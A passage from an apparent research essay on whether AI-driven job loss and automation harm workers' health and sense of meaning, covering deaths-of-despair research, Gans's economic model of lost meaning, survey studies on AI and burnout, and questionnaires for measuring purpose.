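The main rival explanation is that dangerous drugs became much easier to get. In his review of Case and Deaton's book, Ruhm summarizes their history of the opioid epidemic. American doctors began prescribing opioids far more freely for pain, especially after OxyContin came on the market in 1996. Deaths from prescription opioids peaked around 2011, after OxyContin's manufacturer made the pills harder to abuse and other measures reduced prescribing. Many users then switched to heroin, which was cheaper and more dangerous. From 2013, dealers increasingly mixed heroin and other street drugs with fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid.

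This account explains the timing better than the loss of jobs does, because manufacturing had been struggling long before 1996. It also helps explain why death rates kept falling in European countries that had also lost factories.

Case and Deaton accept this history but do not think it is the root cause. In their view, drug companies and weak regulation "poured fuel on the fire" in communities already in distress. They can point out that suicide among white Americans also rose from the late 1990s, which easier access to opioids would not obviously explain.

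The effects of opioid supply and demand are hard to separate, partly because unemployment may affect both. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* (2021), which covers research on overdoses, reports that higher unemployment is associated with more opioid prescribing as well as more misuse. The natural experiments are consistent with both supply and demand contributing, since opioids spread across the whole country but overdoses rose more where factories had closed. The same closures might have led to far fewer deaths if opioids had been scarce, so the estimates from car plants may not apply to a place or time with a different drug supply.

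Overdoses also account for only part of the difference in death rates between people with and without degrees. *Explaining the Widening Divides in US Midlife Mortality* (Foote, Meara and colleagues, 2025) examines deaths from all causes among Americans aged 25 to 64 between 1992 and 2019. Over those years, the gap in life expectancy between college graduates and everyone else grew from 2.6 to 6.3 years. Deaths of despair contributed to this, but they do not explain why death rates in different places grew further apart. Among people without a degree, the death rate in New York fell from 521 to 385 per 100,000, while in Montana it rose from 393 to 472.

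Smoking was the best predictor of these changes, and was much more closely related to them than local job conditions were. This is consistent with the narrowing gap in smoking between graduates and others, because smoking does most of its damage decades later and graduates began to give it up earlier. Graduates now aged 55 to 64 are much less likely ever to have smoked than people of the same age without a degree.

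Foote and colleagues think that smoking caused part of the widening gap in life expectancy, but accept that some of the correlation has other explanations. For example, smoking and opioid addiction might both result from despair, and counties where more people used to smoke did later have more deaths of despair. Their findings are therefore compatible with Case and Deaton's account of overdoses and suicide, but they rule out attributing the whole gap to lost jobs and lost meaning.

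*Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* (2026) lists lost factory jobs, automation, opioids and obesity among the possible causes of the high American death rate. It also calls for more research into why the gap with other countries has widened faster since 2010.

### The fall since 2023

Deaths of despair have recently become less common. TFAH's *Pain in the Nation 2026* (2026), a report from an American public health organisation, reports that the combined rate of alcohol, drug and suicide deaths fell by 4% in 2023 and 16% in 2024. Provisional federal counts suggest that overdose deaths kept falling in 2025.

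| Cause | Deaths per 100,000 in 2023 | Deaths per 100,000 in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 31.3 | 23.1 | −26% |
| Alcohol | 12.6 | 12.1 | −4% |
| Suicide | 14.1 | 13.7 | −3% |

Together, the three rates fell by 9.1 deaths per 100,000, and drugs account for 8.2 of that, or about 90%. Deaths from synthetic opioids, which include fentanyl, fell the most.

A renewed sense of meaning among working-class Americans is unlikely to explain why overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in a single year, because marriages, unions and churches do not recover that fast. Most of the fall must have come from something that acts more quickly, such as a change in the drugs on sale or in the treatment of overdoses. If so, the number of overdose deaths is a poor measure of despair, and much of the earlier increase may not have reflected growing despair either.

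The fall does not completely refute Case and Deaton. On their account, despair makes people vulnerable to drugs, so deaths can fall if the drugs become less deadly, even if despair does not ease. The suicide rate is less sensitive to the opioid market, and it has stayed between 13.3 and 14.2 per 100,000 for the past decade. That gives no sign that despair has grown rapidly or eased much.

### What an assessor can infer about AI

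Suppose a company sells an AI system that answers customer calls, and a fifth of the workers in a small town work at a call centre. The research on car plants and trade gives the company good reason to list early deaths in that town as a possible harm, including deaths among people who never worked at the centre. The risk is probably greater if the workers would lose their health insurance, if few other employers are hiring, and if dangerous drugs are easy to get. The translators at Denise's hospital are a different case, because the town would still have its hospital and most of its jobs.

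Putting a number on those deaths would be overreach. If the town has 1,000 deaths a year and the system reduces employment by one percentage point, the estimate from trade implies 15 more deaths a year, while the estimate from recessions implies 5 fewer. The jobs are in call centres rather than factories, which favours the recession estimate. But jobs usually come back after a recession, and these might not, which makes the loss more like one caused by trade. Neither estimate is based on AI replacing office workers, so the company can't even be confident whether deaths would rise or fall.

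The company should also not describe any additional deaths as the result of lost meaning. The American workers and towns in these studies lost income and often medical care, many during an opioid epidemic. None of the studies separates the effects of those losses from the effects of losing purpose, and none covers people who were replaced but kept their full pay. The results on Medicaid and unemployment insurance suggest that money and health care would prevent some of the deaths, whether or not they gave people a sense of purpose.

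Even if job losses from AI caused no additional deaths, people could still lose their sense of purpose. A former call handler with a secure income and a good doctor could feel useless for thirty years and die at 85, and mortality statistics would not show that harm.

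## How AI can reduce the meaning of a job that still exists

AI has changed the work of many people who still have their jobs. In Denmark, most employers in occupations exposed to AI have introduced chatbots and workers report being more productive, yet Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, says that software engineers who until recently spent much of their time writing code now mainly check and maintain code that AI has written.

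People who keep their jobs as AI changes the work still have a wage, colleagues and a timetable, and they don't have to explain why they aren't working. Research on people who have stopped working therefore can't show whether these jobs have become less meaningful.

### Gans's model

In *Replaceable but Employed*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) describes how AI could make work less meaningful even for someone who never uses it. He assumes that, besides pay, workers value producing something useful and making a difference to the result. A worker's attributable contribution is the part of the output's value that she believes would not exist without her effort. If a machine could do the task, the output is as useful as before, but her attributable contribution is smaller because less would be lost if she didn't do the work.

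Suppose the hospital had kept Denise and she still translated every leaflet herself. A colleague then shows her an AI system that translates a leaflet in ten seconds, almost as well as she does. Patients will benefit from her next leaflet as much as from her last one, but she can no longer think that without her they would have no translation.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how this could affect an employer. A worker's output is worth 100. Before the machine exists, output worth 20 would exist without her, perhaps because an untrained colleague would do some of the work. Once the machine exists, 90 would. Suppose the meaning she gets from the job is worth a tenth of the difference she makes:

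meaning before = (100 − 20) ÷ 10 = 8

meaning after = (100 − 90) ÷ 10 = 1

If a worker could get 60 in wage and meaning combined elsewhere, her employer has to offer at least that much. Before the machine exists, her job gives her 8 in meaning, so the employer can pay her 52. Afterwards the job gives her only 1 in meaning, so the employer has to pay her 59 for the same work.

Now suppose the machine costs the employer 55, with 45 to build and run it and 10 because its output is worth less than the worker's. The machine is more expensive than the worker when she costs 52 but cheaper when she costs 59. The current version of Gans's paper also concludes that, when wages adjust, a machine that could not compete with the original job can still displace it.

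The developer can profit from this. The employer would pay up to 49 for the machine, because 49 plus the 10 in lost quality equals the 59 it would otherwise pay the worker. Building and running the machine costs 45, so the developer can make a profit of almost 4. But total welfare, counting everyone's gains and losses, is lower than before the invention:

| | Before the machine exists | Machine exists, worker stays | Machine replaces worker |
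|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the output | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Meaning to the worker | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| What the worker gives up elsewhere | −60 | −60 | 0 |
| Cost of building and running the machine | 0 | 0 | −45 |
| Total welfare | 48 | 41 | 45 |

The employer is 7 worse off than before and the developer is 4 better off, so the total falls by 3. Once the machine exists, the employer is right to use it, because 45 is better than 41. In this example, the harm comes from the invention, and adopting the machine offsets some of it.

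The example leaves out the machine's other possible benefits, such as translating leaflets that no hospital would have paid a person to translate. It also assumes that the displaced worker finds something equally good elsewhere. Many don't, in which case the total would fall further.

According to Gans, the employer pays for the lost meaning if wages adjust fully. A worker with an existing contract bears the loss herself, up to the amount by which her pay exceeds what she needs to stay. Suppose her contract pays 56, which is 4 more than the 52 she needs. If she then loses 7 in meaning, she bears 4 of the loss, and the employer has to raise her pay by 3 to keep her.

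In practice, workers may bear more of the loss than this. The 60 depends on what other jobs are like, so she might accept less if AI has made those jobs less meaningful too. Her pay would then stay the same, and the employer's accounts would not show that her job had become worse.

Some of the loss falls on workers whose employers never buy the machine. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who are not part of the sale. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each employ one translator, and 900 of the hospitals have promised their patients a human translator. The developer sells to the other 100 and makes a profit of up to 400. The 900 translators who keep their jobs each lose 7 in meaning, or 6,300 in total, and the developer has no financial reason to consider that loss.

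Developers may also have a reason to automate meaningful work. Suppose a meaningful job pays 52 and a dull one pays 55. Once machines exist for both, the meaningful job costs the employer 59, while the cost of the dull job stays the same. A machine that does the meaningful job can therefore sell for more, even though the dull job's higher pay made it look like the better target. The current version of the paper concludes that development can favour the more meaningful, lower-paid task for this reason.

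Gans's July 2026 version put more emphasis on publicity. In it, a developer may profit by demonstrating a machine in public before licensing it, because the demonstration makes the human alternative less valuable. Gans called this a "meaning externality". He also distinguished the machine's quality from its salience, or how much people have it in mind. Unlike better quality, greater salience only weakens human work and doesn't improve the output.

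SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post about the July version, describes two further results. A task that gave a worker meaning can become unpleasant because it is a daily reminder that a machine could do it. Gans also counted meaning as valuable even if it rests on a belief that a truthful demonstration would correct, a choice that is open to dispute. The current abstract attributes the loss to the invention and no longer mentions demonstrations or salience, so the results about publicity are best attributed to the July version.

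### How much meaning a machine could remove

Gans's paper is theoretical, so it can't show how large the loss is in real jobs. The size of the loss depends partly on what workers compare themselves with. Many already know that their employer could replace them with another person. If another translator would have produced output worth 85, the worker in the example started with only 1.5 in meaning, which the machine reduces to 1. In the model, the people who lose the most are those who were hard to replace, such as the only translator in the region who knows both Somali and medical vocabulary.

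AI could also increase a worker's contribution. Suppose she contributed 80 before AI existed, and AI alone now produces output worth 90. If she uses it to produce output worth 180, her contribution rises to 90. But if she only corrects its drafts, raising their value from 90 to 95, her contribution falls to 5. Software engineers who now mostly check code could be in either position, depending on how much worse the product would be without them.

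Employers may have another reason to automate work that people enjoy. Gans's companion paper, *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (2026), is about employers who pay by the hour. They can require a minimum amount of time on each task, but they can't stop people from spending longer on the tasks they like. If Denise spends an extra hour polishing a leaflet while patients wait for her to call back, the hospital can prevent that by automating the leaflets. Employers who can pay a salary for an agreed mix of tasks don't have this problem.

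### Whether people value a task less when AI does it

*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing Gans's idea. The researchers asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written them and others that a human professional had.

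People who thought AI had written the slogans found the task slightly less meaningful and were 13% less likely to contribute one of their own. The slogans were identical, so their quality can't explain the difference. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used two nationally representative samples.

This supports Gans's assumption that people care about more than whether the output is useful. It doesn't fully test his model, in which work can lose meaning just because AI could do it. The participants were doing a short task for a survey, so the effect might be larger for a copywriter who has spent ten years learning to write slogans, or smaller for one who needs the wage. Some participants may instead have lost interest because they concluded that organisers who use AI for slogans don't care much about the campaign.

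*When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' summary of the experiment for Brookings, points out that people still have to guide generative AI, check its work, fix mistakes and take responsibility for the result. Whether this feels like a real contribution seems to vary. In the interviews for *Configuration Work* (2025), people who used language models at work said they spent more of their time copying, pasting, moving and monitoring text. They felt they no longer left traces of themselves in what they produced, even if they were good at writing prompts. They also felt that AI steered them towards tasks that were easy to automate, which were often the ones they cared about least.

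Workers can protect some of their contribution if they are free to decide when to use AI. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) found in interviews that people often limited their use of AI when their own voice or authorship was at stake, even if the AI's version was good enough. They wanted to be able to claim the work as theirs and defend it. They were much less concerned about letting AI conceal how much effort or attention they had put in. A language model did most of the qualitative coding, and human reviewers checked only 50 transcripts, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the finer distinctions.

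Interviews show that people can lose meaning in their work without being exhausted or afraid for their jobs, though they can't show how common these experiences are. In The Straits Times' *Why AI's gains could come with a burnout cost* (2026), Jennifer Jordan describes an executive she was teaching who said, "Sometimes, I wonder why I bother going to work at all." He was not burned out in the usual sense, but machines were taking over more of the tasks that had defined his job, and he no longer knew where he fitted in.

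### Robots in Europe

Industrial robots have been in use for much longer than generative AI, so their effects on the meaning of work are easier to study. A 2024 study by Milena Nikolova, Femke Cnossen and Boris Nikolaev combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on how many robots each industry used. According to SmarterArticles, an average increase of 389% in the number of robots between 2005 and 2020 was associated with a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker.

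That is a small effect for an almost fivefold increase in robots. Someone who had rated the meaningfulness of their work at 80 out of 100 would now rate it at about 77. The loss might be much larger among people who work next to the robots, since the average also includes the many employees of heavily automated industries who work in offices.

Workers in these industries also reported less control over how they did their work, so it is hard to tell whether they found it less meaningful because a robot could do it or because they now had to keep pace with one. Gans's explanation requires only that the robot exists. Unlike the loss of control, it would apply even if the employer never installed the robot. A developer could design machines that leave workers more control, but this would not help workers who find their work less meaningful because a robot can do it.

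Gihleb and colleagues found no detectable change in German workers' job satisfaction as robots spread. This finding is compatible with a loss of meaning, because a worker can be just as satisfied with a job that has become less meaningful but also safer and less tiring.

### The wellbeing of people who work with AI

Most research on people who use AI at work measures stress or burnout rather than meaning. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, cynicism and a feeling of being ineffective at work. Wang and Li (2026), in *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout*, also measured intrinsic motivation, which is closer to meaning because it is people's interest in the work itself.

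Wang and Li surveyed 313 employees in China twice, a month apart. All of them already used AI at work. Those who used AI more in the first survey were less motivated and more burned out in the second, after allowing for how motivated and burned out they had been at the start. People who were more burned out at the start also used AI more later, perhaps because they were too tired to do the work themselves, but this result was not significant in a further check.

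These results don't establish that AI was the cause. A big deadline might lead someone to use AI more in the first month and also leave them exhausted by the second. The participants were also volunteers who were easy to reach, and a month is too short to show whether people adapt.

But in at least one other Chinese survey, people who worked more closely with AI found their work more meaningful and were more engaged in it. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a review of the research, suggests why results differ. In one study it covers, workers who felt more stress from AI technology were more exhausted, while those who felt more capable of using AI were less exhausted. Most of the studies in the review only observed people, so they can't show whether confidence with AI protects workers from exhaustion or whether less exhausted workers are more confident.

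#### Fear of losing the job

People may also feel worse because they expect AI to replace them. A survey published in *Frontiers in Public Health* in November 2026 covered 337 information and communication technology workers in China. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, those who worried more about new technology replacing employees were more likely to work compulsively. This link was stronger among people who found their work more meaningful. A month later, those who worked compulsively showed more signs of burnout.

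SmarterArticles treats this as evidence that the loss of meaning described by Gans is worst for those who care most about their work, but the survey doesn't show that. Someone who loves her job has more to lose if it disappears, so she may well work late to protect it while finding it as meaningful as ever. The researchers also measured burnout only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had increased. Overwork might lead to burnout, or the same demanding jobs might have long involved both.

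Lost meaning is generally hard to separate from job insecurity. *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* argues that people get part of their identity from belonging to an occupation, so if they think AI could replace it, they may come to see their work as less important and distinctive, and therefore less meaningful. But *Impact of artificial intelligence and work digitalization on mental health*, a review of the wider research, found that awareness of automation often seems to harm wellbeing by making people feel insecure or overloaded.

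Studying people whose employers can't easily dismiss them, such as tenured professors, would help to separate loss of meaning from job insecurity. If their work became less meaningful to them as AI improved, fear of losing the job would be an unlikely reason. The distinction matters because an employer could relieve insecurity with a credible promise to keep people on, but that promise wouldn't help a worker who felt that her contribution no longer mattered.

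Gallup found that Americans are more likely to fear losing their jobs within five years if generative AI can do more of the tasks in their occupation, and that the gap between more and less exposed workers began to widen in early 2026. People who feel supported at work are less afraid, so two translators whose jobs are equally exposed could react very differently to the same AI system, depending on what their managers tell them.

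#### Doubts about whether the work was ever useful

AI might also make people question whether their output is useful at all. Horwath, director of AI operations at a creative technology company, writes about this in *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* (2026). He describes a man on a train who spent half an hour on a call explaining profit margins in a monotone, then took out knitting needles. The man was making a hat for his niece because he wanted to do something, and Horwath saw him look proud for the first time that morning.

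Horwath says that more and more of his peers feel this way, including well-paid people whose jobs are fairly safe. They now suspect that office work is pointless and perhaps always was. In Gans's model, workers doubt that the output depends on them, but they never doubt that it is useful. If Horwath is right, AI may have drawn attention to a lack of meaning that was already there. His essay is based on conversations in his own circle, though, and people in technology have had other reasons to be gloomy, such as a shortage of openings for new graduates.

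#### Better results among frontline workers

The results are more favourable for people who have to be physically present to do their jobs. *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (Davison, 2026) reports on a survey of 8,200 such workers in ten countries, in which those who used AI at work were less likely to say they were burned out. UKG, which ran the survey, sells AI software for managing staff, and employers who give frontline workers new tools may also treat them better in other ways. But the result is plausible. A nurse who uses AI to fill in forms may lose some drudgery but very little of her contribution, because she still looks after the patients herself.

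### Whether AI will take the tasks people value

The nurse benefits because AI takes a task she doesn't much care about. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this is likely to be typical. In the study, 202 workers rated tasks they knew well on 33 questions, including whether a task made them happy, gave them freedom, helped them build relationships, felt worthwhile or seemed pointless. The 171 tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation.

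To cover more of the economy, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer the same questions about 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. They used patents to estimate which tasks were exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up. Among tasks that people mainly do on a computer, they compared 3,179 that were likely exposed with 2,349 that were not.

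Seven of the 33 ratings clearly differed between the two groups:

| Higher for exposed tasks | Higher for less exposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Creativity | Emotional awareness |
| Happiness | Contact in person |
| Freedom in how to do the task | Building relationships |
| | Social connection |

Tasks exposed to AI include drafting an art director's first layouts and building an actuary's probability tables for natural disasters. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that the main risk of AI is "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment.

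That conclusion goes beyond the results. The study found that exposed tasks tend to be more enjoyable and allow more freedom, while less exposed tasks involve more contact with other people. The seven did not include the question about whether a task felt meaningful or worthwhile, or the questions about whether it seemed pointless. The study therefore found no clear sign that AI will mainly take over either meaningful or pointless tasks.

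The differences may also be small. Ranjit and colleagues counted any statistically significant gap of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale, although they found larger gaps in some sectors. GPT-4o's ratings were typically about 1.1 points away from a worker's, only slightly further than workers' ratings were from one another. Random errors of that size largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but if GPT-4o consistently overrated exposed tasks by even a tenth of a point, it could create a gap that doesn't exist. Its ratings were more optimistic than people's in some sectors. When the researchers used only the workers' ratings, six of the seven differences held up, all except creativity.

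*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that enjoyable work is no longer safe from automation. It compares 417 jobs using survey data on satisfaction and meaning from the pay-data company Payscale. The jobs most exposed to automation according to a 2013 estimate tended to be the least satisfying and meaningful. When a 2023 estimate was used instead, this relationship was weaker or even reversed. O'Neill and colleagues give teachers, therapists and senior executives as examples of people in satisfying jobs whose tasks AI could now automate.

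Part of this change may have arisen because the 2013 estimate measured how easily machines could take over a job, while the 2023 estimate measured how many of its tasks language models could speed up. A therapist might be highly exposed on the second measure because AI can write up her notes, even though she still spends most of the day with her patients. This would also explain how therapists can be exposed even though Ranjit and colleagues found that tasks involving emotions and relationships are less exposed.

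Workers would prefer AI to start with the tasks they find pointless. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) analysed 620 ratings by the same 202 workers. They scored how pointless each task seemed using five questions based on Graeber's description of pointless jobs. When a task scored one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to hand it over to AI completely was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement.

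People can find some tasks in their job much more meaningful than others. A nurse in the study found it highly purposeful to order and interpret diagnostic tests, but less meaningful to record patients' vital signs. If AI did the recording and left her the tests, her job might become more meaningful. However, the study shows only what workers want. It did not follow anyone who had handed over a pointless task to see how they used the time, and an employer might fill that time with more of the same kind of work.

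Workers often can't choose which tasks to give to AI. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide, often under pressure to improve efficiency. The researchers suggest that AI tools could ask people to write down their main ideas before the tool drafts anything, offer several alternatives instead of one finished version, and let people mark the parts they want to do themselves. They have not tested whether these features would make work more meaningful. If Gans is right, the features would help only partly, because Denise could choose to do the leaflets herself but would still know that the machine could have done them.

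## Measuring meaning and purpose

A survey about job satisfaction or burnout could easily miss a loss of meaning, because a worker whose job has become less meaningful may still like her pay and hours and be no more tired than before. Psychologists have questionnaires that measure meaning and purpose directly, though some only work for people who have a job.

### The main questionnaires and diaries

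| Instrument | Length | Sample item, paraphrased | Scoring | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryff's purpose-in-life scale | 3 to 20 items, often 7 | I no longer see the point of setting goals | Average rating, from 1 to 6 or 1 to 7 | Purpose in anyone's life, with or without a job |
| Meaning in Life Questionnaire | 10 items | I know what makes my life matter | Separate scores for having meaning and searching for it | Meaning in life as a whole |
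| Work and Meaning Inventory | 10 items | What I do at work makes no difference to anyone | Total from 10 to 70, or three part scores | People who still have a job |
| Latent and Manifest Benefits scale | 36 or 18 items | I have too little to fill my day | Six scores, one for each of Jahoda's latent benefits and one for money | What someone lost along with a job |
| "Worthwhile" question | 1 item | How worthwhile are the things you do? | 0 to 10 | National trends |
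| Time-use diary with meaning ratings | One day's activities | How meaningful was this activity? | Average rating, weighted by time | Which activities people find meaningful |

When an item is worded negatively, like the one about goals, researchers reverse its rating so that a higher score always means more purpose or meaning.

The psychologist Carol Ryff designed her purpose scale as one of six measures of wellbeing. *Purpose in Life in Older Adults* (AshaRani, Lai and colleagues, 2022) found that the scale was the most common measure of purpose in research on people over 65. Researchers have used many versions of it, with different lengths and scoring rules, so scores from different studies often can't be compared. They also still dispute how well the shorter versions work.

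*The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Steger, Frazier and colleagues, 2006) measures having meaning and searching for it separately, with five items each. If Denise started looking for a new direction after AI took over her leaflets, her search score would rise even if her life seemed as meaningful as before. A high search score isn't necessarily a bad sign. American students who searched more tended to have slightly less meaning, but *Positive childhood experiences and life satisfaction among Chinese college students* found that students who searched more had much more meaning. Three of the five items about having meaning also mention purpose, so the questionnaire can't show that one has changed without the other.

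The Work and Meaning Inventory, from Steger, Dik and Duffy's *Work as Meaning Inventory* (2012), measures whether people find their work meaningful, whether it helps them understand themselves and the world, and whether it serves a greater good. In *Work Meaning in Self and World Perspective*, Puchalska-Kamińska, Czerw and Roczniewska instead divide meaning into two parts, one about the self and one about the world. Neither fully measures a worker's attributable contribution. For example, a translator can truthfully agree that her leaflets help patients even if a machine could have written them. A survey testing Gans's model would also need a question such as how much would have been lost if she had not done the work.

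To measure Jahoda's latent benefits, Muller, Creed and colleagues (*The Development and Preliminary Testing of a Scale*, 2005) interviewed 33 unemployed Australians and turned their descriptions into pairs of opposite statements. Respondents mark where they fall between each pair on a seven-point scale. The wording suits people with and without jobs, so researchers can give a worker the same questions before and after she loses her job. Kovacs, Batinic and colleagues (*Development of a shortened version of the Latent and Manifest Benefits*, 2019) cut the scale from 36 items to 18. The short form has since been given to over 9,000 people in a German panel survey.

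Some of the 36 items fit AI displacement badly. The status items measure whether friends and family value a person's company and help. Denise could score highly on all of them and still feel that the hospital had no use for her. The time structure items score a lot of spare time as a loss, but it may not be one for someone who is on full pay and enjoys it.

The single "worthwhile" question is much quicker. ONS, Britain's national statistics office, has asked it in a large household survey since 2011, and counts answers from 0 to 4 as low and 9 or 10 as very high. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends the same question for official surveys everywhere, but warns against asking it when people have just been thinking about one part of their lives, such as work. The question covers everything a person does, including raising children, so a loss of meaning at work might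 hardly change the answer.

Diaries can show which parts of a person's day have become less meaningful. Researchers can add a rating for meaning to an episode-by-episode diary like the one Knabe and colleagues used to compare the moods of employed and unemployed Germans. The American Time Use Survey has done this in some years for three activities a day. A diary might show that Denise found translating meaningful but finds checking drafts pointless. It would not show whether she had any aims beyond that day, so it can't replace a measure of purpose.

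### Reliability, validity and sensitivity to change

A reliable questionnaire gives similar results when nothing has changed. Researchers check this by asking the same people twice, or by calculating how well the answers to different items agree, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a large American survey, this agreement was only 0.36 for a three-item version of Ryff's scale and 0.71 for a seven-item version, according to *Do Purpose in Life and Social Support Mediate the Association between Religiousness/Spirituality*. If these figures are a fair guide to random error, they show how much of a real effect each version would hide:

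measured effect = true effect × √reliability

A true fall of 0.1 standard deviations would be measured as 0.06 on the three-item version and 0.08 on the seven-item version. A study using the three-item version would need about twice as many people to detect it.

A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The older Purpose in Life Test includes an item about seriously considering suicide, so a depressed person could get a low score even if she knew what she was living for. Steger, Frazier and colleagues left such items out of their questionnaire, but students who scored higher on it still tended to be less depressed and more satisfied with their lives, with correlations of −0.48 and 0.46. This may be because meaning protects people from depression. But a survey should also measure mood and life satisfaction, to show whether meaning has changed independently of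 them. Researchers would also need the life satisfaction scores to express any loss in wellbeing-years.

Ryff's purpose scale has a similar problem. *Psychometric evaluation and predictive validity of Ryff's psychological well-being items* reports that in her original sample the scale correlated at up to 0.72 with other parts of her questionnaire. Someone who scores low on purpose may therefore be unhappy with themselves in general.

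A questionnaire is sensitive to change if people's scores change when their lives do. If each person always gave the same answers, the questionnaire would be perfectly reliable but could not detect an effect of AI. When students answered one questionnaire twice, a month apart, their scores for having meaning in life correlated at 0.70. Some of the difference between the two sets of scores was random error, and some may have been real change.

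Scores near the top of a scale also have little room to rise. In the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50, the quarter of people with the most purpose averaged 5.8 out of 6. An AI tool that gave these people more purpose would barely raise their scores, while one that took purpose away could lower them a lot. A survey of such people could therefore make AI look more harmful overall than it is.

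### Whether purpose predicts health

People with more purpose tend to live longer, but healthy people may also find it easier to have a sense of purpose. An analysis of 12,998 people in the Health and Retirement Study tested whether a rise in purpose predicts better health later, as a way to separate these two effects.

The researchers used three surveys, spaced four years apart. They took people's health, income, personality and sense of purpose from the first, their sense of purpose again from the second, and 35 indicators of health and wellbeing from the third. They then compared people with different levels of purpose in the second survey, adjusting for the level they had reported in the first.

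The quarter of people with the most purpose were 46% less likely to die over the next four years than the quarter with the least. They were also 43% less likely to be depressed and 28% less likely to have physical limitations. Purpose did not clearly predict diabetes, high blood pressure, cancer, heart disease, smoking or heavy drinking.

Of the 35 indicators, 23 were significantly better among people with the most purpose, and 18 of those differences remained significant under a stricter test that accounted for the number of comparisons. Twelve of those 18 indicators measured feelings and attitudes, including purpose itself.

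This is still a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have more purpose. They adjusted for health as it was in the first survey, four years before they measured purpose again. A man might learn in the second year that he has heart failure, give up his plans, report less purpose in the second survey, and die before the third. His illness would have caused both the loss of purpose and the death, but the loss of purpose would appear to have contributed to the death.

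The researchers calculated that, to explain the whole difference in deaths, a hidden cause like this would have to be associated with both purpose and death by a factor of about 3.1 each, beyond everything they had already adjusted for. A serious new illness could easily raise the risk of death that much, but it is less clear that it would affect purpose as strongly. Purpose may therefore have some effect on health. However, the participants were about 65 on average, and the study did not examine why their purpose had changed, so a developer shouldn't use the 46% to predict how many younger workers would die if AI reduced their sense of purpose.

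### What can make the answers misleading

Researchers need to survey the same people several times because people adapt to new circumstances. Someone who feels aimless for a year after losing her job may then find other things to do and feel as purposeful as before. Her recovery is real, but a single survey three years after the job loss would miss the bad year, and a single survey after one month could make the harm look permanent.

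Sometimes a person's rating stays the same but what they mean by it changes. Denise might rate her activities 8 out of 10 for worthwhileness while hundreds of patients read her leaflets every week. Two years after losing the work, she might give an 8 again because her idea of a worthwhile week has shrunk to tidying the garden and phoning her sons. Researchers can check for this by asking her to rate her old life again and comparing the answer with her original rating. If she now gives it a 10, she may have changed how she uses the scale, or she may remember the past as better than it was. Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same fictional person each time, because a change in those ratings can't come from a change in their own lives.

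People also justify the lives they have. A translator who has agreed to spend her days correcting machine drafts may persuade herself that this was always the important part of the job. A manager who paid for the system has a similar reason to say that his team now finds its work more meaningful. Questions about specific behaviour, such as whether someone has started anything new in the past month, are less prone to this bias than general questions about meaning.

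Where people value work highly, they may give the answers they think others expect. Workers may exaggerate how much their jobs mean to them, and people without jobs may be embarrassed to admit they are enjoying themselves. This misreporting is different from the harm that the norm to work does to unemployed people, who really do feel worse because of it. An anonymous questionnaire can reduce the embarrassment, but it can't change what people have come to believe about themselves.

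The survey method can affect the answers too. ONS found that people answer wellbeing questions more positively by telephone than face to face, and that scores were higher in its telephone survey than in an online one. A survey that moved from telephone to online in the year an AI system came out could show a fall in purpose that never happened. ONS also puts its wellbeing questions before those on employment, because thinking about work can affect the answers.

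### Why job satisfaction and usage logs are poor substitutes

Many employers already measure job satisfaction, but only people with jobs can answer. The OECD's version of the question is explicitly for employed people only. This can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose 100 translators rate their jobs 6 out of 10 on average, and the 20 who lose their jobs had given an average of 4. The average among the remaining 80 is then:

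(100 × 6 − 20 × 4) ÷ 80 = 6.5

Average satisfaction has risen by half a point, although nobody is more satisfied and 20 people are out of work.

AI developers have detailed logs of how people use their systems. These logs are easy to analyse, but they are more useful for measuring when AI reached an occupation and which tasks it took over than for measuring meaning. A log of a thousand translated leaflets doesn't show whether the person who used to do this work was relieved or upset, and heavy use may only mean that a manager required it. The logs also leave out people who lost their jobs to the system and, if Gans is right, people who never used it but whose work lost meaning because it exists.

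### A survey that could detect an effect of AI

Researchers would need to start measuring before a product's release, and ideally before its announcement, because people's work could lose meaning as soon as they learn what the product can do. Usually only the developer knows the date that far ahead, so it would have to run the survey itself or tell independent researchers the date in confidence. Researchers can still collect a baseline for the next product, but a baseline from before generative AI can only come from long-running surveys such as the Health and Retirement Study, which has measured purpose since 2006.

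They would then survey workers in exposed and less exposed occupations several times. They could sort the occupations using the patent-based index that Ranjit and colleagues used, counting the top quarter of tasks as exposed. Ranjit and colleagues surveyed workers only once, so their study can't show whether the meaning of a task changed, but other researchers could ask the same questions before and after a release.

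Suppose average purpose falls by 0.15 standard deviations in the exposed occupations and by 0.05 in the others over the same year. A recession or a bad winter could explain a fall that both groups share, so the estimated effect of AI is the difference:

−0.15 − (−0.05) = −0.10 standard deviations

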